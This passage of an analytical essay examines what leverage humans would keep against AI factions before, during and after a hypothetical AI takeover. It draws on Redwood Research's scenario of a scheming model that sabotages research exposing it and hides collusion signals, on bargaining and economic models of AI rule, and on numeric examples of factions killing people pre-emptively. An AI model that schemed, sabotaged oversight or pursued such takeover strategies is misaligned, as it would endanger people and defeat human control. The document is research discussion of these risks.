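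| What people hold | Before a takeover | While control is contested | After defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical labour | Nearly all building and repair | Any faction that wants to grow needs it | Useful until robots can replace it |
| Power stations and chip factories | People can switch them off | People can still withhold or sabotage them | People may run them for a faction, under guard |
| Legal title and money | Can pay for help and back a contract | Worth whatever the courts can still enforce | Worth nothing unless a faction enforces it |
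| Information | People can question systems separately and check their records | People know the local equipment and places | Soon out of date |
| Numbers | Voters, workers and customers | Hard for any faction to watch or control | Need land and energy that a faction may want |

Legal ownership of an AI system may lose its value before anyone takes it away. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations that keep the legal right and physical access to switch one off but find it hard to do so because they have no other way to do the work. They could use that right if they had tested fallback systems and staff who still knew the job. Without these, they are in something like the position of Manco Inca, who ruled in Cuzco in name while Pizarro held power.

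Information would give humans little lasting leverage, because a faction needs to learn each fact only once. Numbers protected the Poles, but they would not protect humans in the same way, because AI systems can copy themselves. Humans could still bargain with their labour and the places where they work, but only for as long as AI systems need them.

### Deals before a takeover

Researchers are already discussing the early form of courting, but with humans courting an AI system. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) sets out how a company might buy the help of a misaligned system that is too weak to seize power. Its example begins in March 2028, when a company has automated software engineering with a system called CoCo-Q, which secretly has goals of its own. CoCo-Q knows it has little chance of taking over, so it mostly does its job and quietly sabotages research that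 might expose it. In December the company deploys a stronger successor, CoCo-R, and this leads to an AI takeover.

Redwood Research thinks a deal with CoCo-Q could have kept the company from deploying CoCo-R. The company would give money to a foundation whose trustees represented CoCo-Q's interests. In return, CoCo-Q would demonstrate its own misalignment, stop its sabotage, report security holes and reveal any secret signals that systems use to collude. The company would train CoCo-Q on documents about the deal, because it would otherwise forget the conversation. Most of the money would stay in escrow until better tools could show whether CoCo-Q had kept its side of the deal.

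CoCo-Q can side with the humans or with its successor, so it holds the position France held in January 1815, and humans are one of the sides competing for its support. Humans have an advantage because they already exist and can negotiate openly, while the successor cannot yet promise anything and may not share CoCo-Q's goals. Redwood Research compares CoCo-Q to someone in a besieged city who considers betraying the city to the attackers, and notes that conquerors have a mixed record of rewarding such people.

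The human promise is again the weak point. The system could not sue a company that refused to pay, and companies already tell their systems false things to test them. The system also risks more than the company does by opening talks, since it may reveal itself and then forget what it said while the company keeps the record. The foundation is meant to help, because the system would have to place more of its trust in the trustees than in the company, but it would be no use after a takeover.

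Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that the growth of AI power is a deeper problem. He uses Fearon's model of war as a failed bargain. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each side between 40 and 60 per cent. If the AI side's chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, war is worth 64 per cent to it and 16 per cent to humans, and it has no reason to keep to an even split. Humans who see this coming are in the same position as a declining victor and may prefer to fight early, and AI systems that expect this may strike first.

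Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large shift in power towards AI systems. More data and computing power make them predictably better, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems increasingly help to improve AI systems. The two sides would have time to adjust the terms of a bargain during a gradual shift, but not during a sudden one. The most obvious subjects for a bargain are also the hardest to settle, because agreeing on them would itself shift power. A limited right for AI systems to improve themselves would shift some power towards them, and an off-switch that they agreed to accept would shift power towards humans.

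Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI trying to preserve itself might make a mutually beneficial deal with people while it is too weak to disempower them. They expect such a deal to last only until the AI is strong enough to do so. Goldstein limits his argument to AI with roughly human levels of power. He writes that bargaining models do not apply to far stronger systems, just as they do not apply to people who step on anthills. His paper therefore covers the period before a takeover and the struggle over it, but not what comes afterwards.

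### How much AI still needed people in 2026

An AI system that escaped in 2026 could not have lasted long without people. Bengio and colleagues point out that until robots are as dexterous and common as humans, a rogue system would depend on human industry for energy and hardware. They do not think this would give people much control, because the system could pay individuals or companies for particular tasks, hack equipment, or persuade a few leaders who give orders to everyone else. Workers who do not know they are working for an AI cannot use their labor to bargain with it.

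Their work is in demand. TechRadar's *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* reports that 53 per cent of operators had trouble filling posts, up from 46 per cent a year earlier, with electrical skills among the hardest to find. *Google data center lead says 'hundreds of thousands' of skilled trade jobs* (Fore, 2026) gives the manager's estimate of how many skilled trade jobs were open across the United States, though not all of them involve data centres.

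These shortages are mostly in construction and maintenance, and an AI faction would need construction workers more. A single data centre takes hundreds or even thousands of people to build but only dozens to run, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *数据中心催生庞大用工需求，谷歌高管称全美存在数十万个技术工种缺口*. A faction that seized existing data centres could therefore keep them going with a small staff, whom it could pay well or threaten. It would need far more people to keep doubling its hardware, and as long as people do the building, that need would slow the growth that makes humans irrelevant.

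Chips are harder still. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) traces them through design software, manufacturing equipment, materials, fabrication, memory and packaging, several of which have few suppliers and no easy substitute. No company or country controls the whole chain. Two AI factions that each held part of it might need each other's factories more than they needed people, which would give them a reason to settle.

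How long this will last is a matter of judgement. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes watching for the point at which a population of AI systems could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. She thinks it plausible within five to ten years, and in an Asterisk interview, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she calls it more likely than not within ten. She considers this a fairly late milestone and suggests forecasting weaker ones, defined by how many people a given number of AI systems would need and whether those people would need expertise of their own or could follow the systems' instructions.

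Those weaker milestones matter most for leverage. AI systems seem to need self-sufficiency to kill everyone and survive, so a faction that took over earlier would have to keep some people alive. If it needed five million workers, though, that would protect only those workers, not the other eight billion people. If their work only required following instructions, the faction could replace any who refused.

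*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats humans and AI systems as populations that evolve together. Under its assumptions, AI systems that depend on people cannot drive the human population to zero, even if they help people too little for that population to grow. This protection can weaken when the systems learn to maintain themselves, or when limited human help is spread over more and more of them. People could in principle favour the systems that treat humans well, but this practice lasts only if enough people already take part.

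### Thompson: a ruler that needs its subjects

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) asks how a system would treat people if it cared nothing for them and was too strong to punish. In his example, the system wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. The system buys the zinc as long as a government can punish theft and finds it worthwhile. Thompson then supposes that the government loses this power.

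Suppose first that equally strong AI systems rule neighbouring areas, and people can move part of their zinc production from one to another. A system that takes everything gets a large haul once, after which people leave for good. If it takes a moderate share each year, which Thompson calls skimming, they stay. Let taking everything yield 100 this year and 10 a year afterwards, and let skimming yield 40 every year. (The figures are invented.) Thompson's condition for skimming is:

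δ(100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40

Here δ is how much the system values next year's income compared with this year's. The system skims if δ is at least two thirds, so a patient system restrains itself. Thompson calls the arrangement a "market for theft". It works only if the systems do not collude and the rival takes less than the home system would after a confiscation.

People who produce something and are able to leave have leverage even if they are not pivotal in a war, and a small group's output counts in proportion to its size. But moving brings losses, as it did for the Iroquois who left for the Grand River.

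If people cannot move, because the systems collude or one has no serious rivals, they face what Thompson treats as a monopolist. It still has a reason to limit what it takes, since people who lose everything have little incentive to produce more. The same condition applies, with taxation in place of skimming. Thompson expects a digital system with no natural lifespan to be patient, and warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term could make them more predatory. He also thinks a monopolist might bind itself to a fixed tax to encourage production. In the conclusion he extends the argument to slavery, where a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if doing so raised output.

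In his bleakest case, the system has only one chance to take anything. People then produce just enough to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing, so a system that wants more has to pay in advance. A defeated side would want those terms from an unreliable patron. The case assumes that the system cannot force people to work.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the system nor leave, and the system cares little about the future. But he also assumes that confiscation reduces later output. If machines could work the seized mines and produce 50 a year, the system would get 100 and then 50 every year, compared with 40 a year from taxing, so it would not prefer the tax however patient it was. A patient system would be more willing to pay for the machines.

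His answer is comparative advantage. Even a system that is better than people at everything has more valuable uses for its computing power than mining zinc, so it gains by leaving the mining to people. This holds as long as computing power is scarce and people use little that the system wants. Bengio and colleagues think AI systems would be more like an invasive species competing with a native one than a predator that needs its prey, because AI systems are built to do the work that people do.

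### Mohseni: when the exchange ends

Mohseni's (2026) model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* centres on AI systems' need for human cooperation. Humans and AI systems divide one unit of resources. The AI side's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human cooperation, so at θ = 1 it does not need humans. Humans need a share *x*ₕ of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI.

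An AI side that does not care about people will give them at most the share of output that their cooperation adds. This is 1 − θ, where θ is the share it could produce alone. If it could produce 70 per cent alone, it would give people up to 30 per cent of the resources. If people need a tenth of the resources to match their lives before AI, a trade can benefit both sides only while θ is below 0.9. People must also get enough to keep working, which this example assumes takes less than a tenth. The AI side's capability does not affect the condition, because greater capability raises its gain from cooperation and what it could do alone by the same proportion.

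Humans have one other source of leverage in the model, the damage they could do if bargaining failed. If that damage is a fraction γ of the AI side's potential output, humans can stay as well off as before only while *x*ₕ is less than 1 − θ + γ. As the AI side grows, the same amount of damage is a smaller fraction of its potential output, so γ shrinks unless the damage humans can do grows at the same rate.

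If several AI systems bid for human help, the human share would rise, as in Thompson's market, but never above 1 − θ. Mohseni writes that competition sets a price for human work but "does not create demand for what humans supply." Groups of people would also compete with each other. If an AI side can get the same work from any of several groups, each group ends up no better off than it would have been without a deal. American data centres may badly need electricians, but electricians have no leverage over a faction unless they refuse together.

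Mohseni considers whether lasting partnerships between very unequal species are grounds for hope. Cells have kept their mitochondria, the structures that supply their energy, for a very long time. But one microbe, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do a job it had needed them for. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

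Thompson and Mohseni disagree less about AI rule than their conclusions suggest, because they use different standards. Thompson asks whether people can escape total confiscation, while Mohseni asks whether they will be as well off as before AI. A tax system that left people only enough to keep them working would count as a success for Thompson and a failure for Mohseni, whose model predicts that outcome if the AI side has nearly all the bargaining power. Thompson also thinks the AI side's patience protects people, while Mohseni counts it among the advantages that let the AI side drive a harder bargain.

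Thompson and Mohseni disagree mainly about whether human work keeps its value. Mohseni argues that comparative advantage shows only that people add something, when they need to add more than the share it takes to keep them. He assumes, without claiming to prove, that AI independence will grow with capability. If new kinds of work for people kept appearing, AI's dependence on them need not end. He also accepts that an AI side might leave people alone if it wanted nothing they had, though he thinks systems with unlimited goals would compete with them for land, energy and materials. On the evidence of 2026, Thompson's ruler seems to describe the near future better, but Mohseni's condition seems more useful for judging when that ruler would stop holding back.

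### A split after two doublings, and after ten

Neither economic model covers France's position, in which one conqueror sought the defeated party's help against another. The analyses by Goldstein and Redwood Research end before humans are defeated. No study examines a warring AI faction trying to recruit disempowered humans, so the rest of the argument is inference from the historical cases and the formula for the closing window.

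Suppose, with invented numbers, that two AI factions jointly defeat humanity and are left with strengths of 50 and 45, while humans have 40. Humans could then tip the balance by joining the weaker faction, because the gap between the factions is only 5. If the factions keep doubling in strength while humans stay the same, the gap doubles too. It reaches 40 after log₂(40/5) = 3 doublings, and humans are then no longer decisive.

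| | Split after two doublings | Split after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Factions | 200 and 180 | 51,200 and 46,080 |
| Gap | 20 | 5,120 |
| Humans | 40 | 40 |
| If humans join the weaker faction | It wins, 220 to 200 | It loses, 46,120 to 51,200 |
| Percentage points added to its chance of winning | 5.0 | 0.02 |

The last row again assumes that a side's chance of winning equals its share of total strength. After two doublings, the weaker faction has good reason to make humans an offer. After ten, it might not notice whether it had human support. A split the day after the takeover might come too soon to help humans, because at a strength of 40 they would frighten both factions almost as much as the factions frightened each other. In this example, the useful period runs from about the first doubling to the third.

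Whether that period is long enough to use depends on how quickly the factions double. Humans would have three years if the factions doubled every year, but only three months if they doubled every month. That is less than the seven months that passed between the peace of 1814 and France's secret treaty.

The formula adds human strength to a faction's strength, which may be wrong for work that a faction cannot do itself. If human operators raised the output of everything a faction owned by an eighth, they would lift the weaker faction from 45 to about 51 at the start, and from 46,080 to 51,840 after ten doublings. They would be decisive both times because their contribution would grow in proportion to the faction's strength, which is why capability drops out of Mohseni's condition. In this version, people would lose their leverage when the factions learned to do without them, however few doublings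 had passed, and a faction at war would have strong reason to learn quickly.

### How a late quarrel could still help

After ten doublings, humans of strength 40 could decide a contest only if the rivals' strengths were within 0.08 per cent of each other. Factions trained in similar ways on similar data might stay close, but they are unlikely to stay that close for long.

A veto over something scarce would be worth more. Mohseni shows that people can keep leverage through something the AI side cannot get elsewhere, if one group or a coalition controls it. After defeat, a physical chokepoint would probably not last, since a faction could seize a factory or build another. A veto might last longer if it were built into the AI systems, for example through hardware that needs a key only people hold. People would have to build it while they could still halt AI development, because a later bargain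 would reflect the AI side's greater power. Even then, the systems might learn to get around it.

Such a veto might benefit only a few people. In one of Mohseni's calculations, a small elite that controls what AI depends on stays as well off as before until AI is nearly independent, while everyone else falls behind much earlier. Paullu Inca's family similarly prospered under Spanish rule while most Andeans did not.

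After many doublings, the best hope for humans is an AI faction that values people for their own sake. It would have a reason to protect them even if they could offer nothing in return, and it could insist on their safety as part of its share in a settlement. The quarrel among the victors would still matter, because without it the faction's partners might have outvoted it. By then, humans could do little to influence the result. Whether such a faction existed would depend on how people had trained AI systems years earlier.

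Caring about people would also put an AI system at a disadvantage. Mohseni finds that when AI systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep, those that leave more to people lose ground to those that leave nothing, unless someone reliably punishes the selfish ones. Suppose two factions start with equal strength and would each double every period, but one gives people a twentieth of its growth. After ten periods it has 78 per cent of its rival's strength. If several systems cared about people, each would also prefer that another provide for them.

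### How a quarrel could make things worse

A faction that fears humans will join its rival may destroy them first. In the two-doubling example, humans joining the rival would cut the stronger faction's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. If the prize equals the factions' combined strength of 380, preventing that is worth about 19 to the stronger faction. After ten doublings the cut is only 0.02 points, but the prize is 97,280, so prevention is worth about 21. The faction has almost the same reason to remove people as before, and it is more than 250 times as strong. Being too weak to matter would therefore not make people safe from a pre-emptive attack. Keeping the means of sabotage, as Mohseni advises, would give a faction one more reason to attack them.

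Factions short of robots could also use people as troops and labourers, as both Spanish parties in Peru used ordinary Andeans. A faction might promise its recruits something, but it would not have to if they could not refuse.

Fighting between AI factions could kill people even if neither side wanted them dead. Goldstein argues that states limit their wars partly because each has civilians and cities that the other could hit in return. AI systems may have no civilians, and many of their data centres may be in human cities. Two AI factions would have even less reason than an AI side at war with humanity to respect limits that protect only people. Biological weapons would not hurt the machines on either side. Bengio and colleagues estimate that societies would need months or years to develop and distribute a vaccine against an engineered virus, even with help from friendly AI.

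If one faction had robots while its rival still relied on human crews to run its power stations, the rival's dependence on people would become a weakness. The easiest way to cripple the rival might be to kill the crews.
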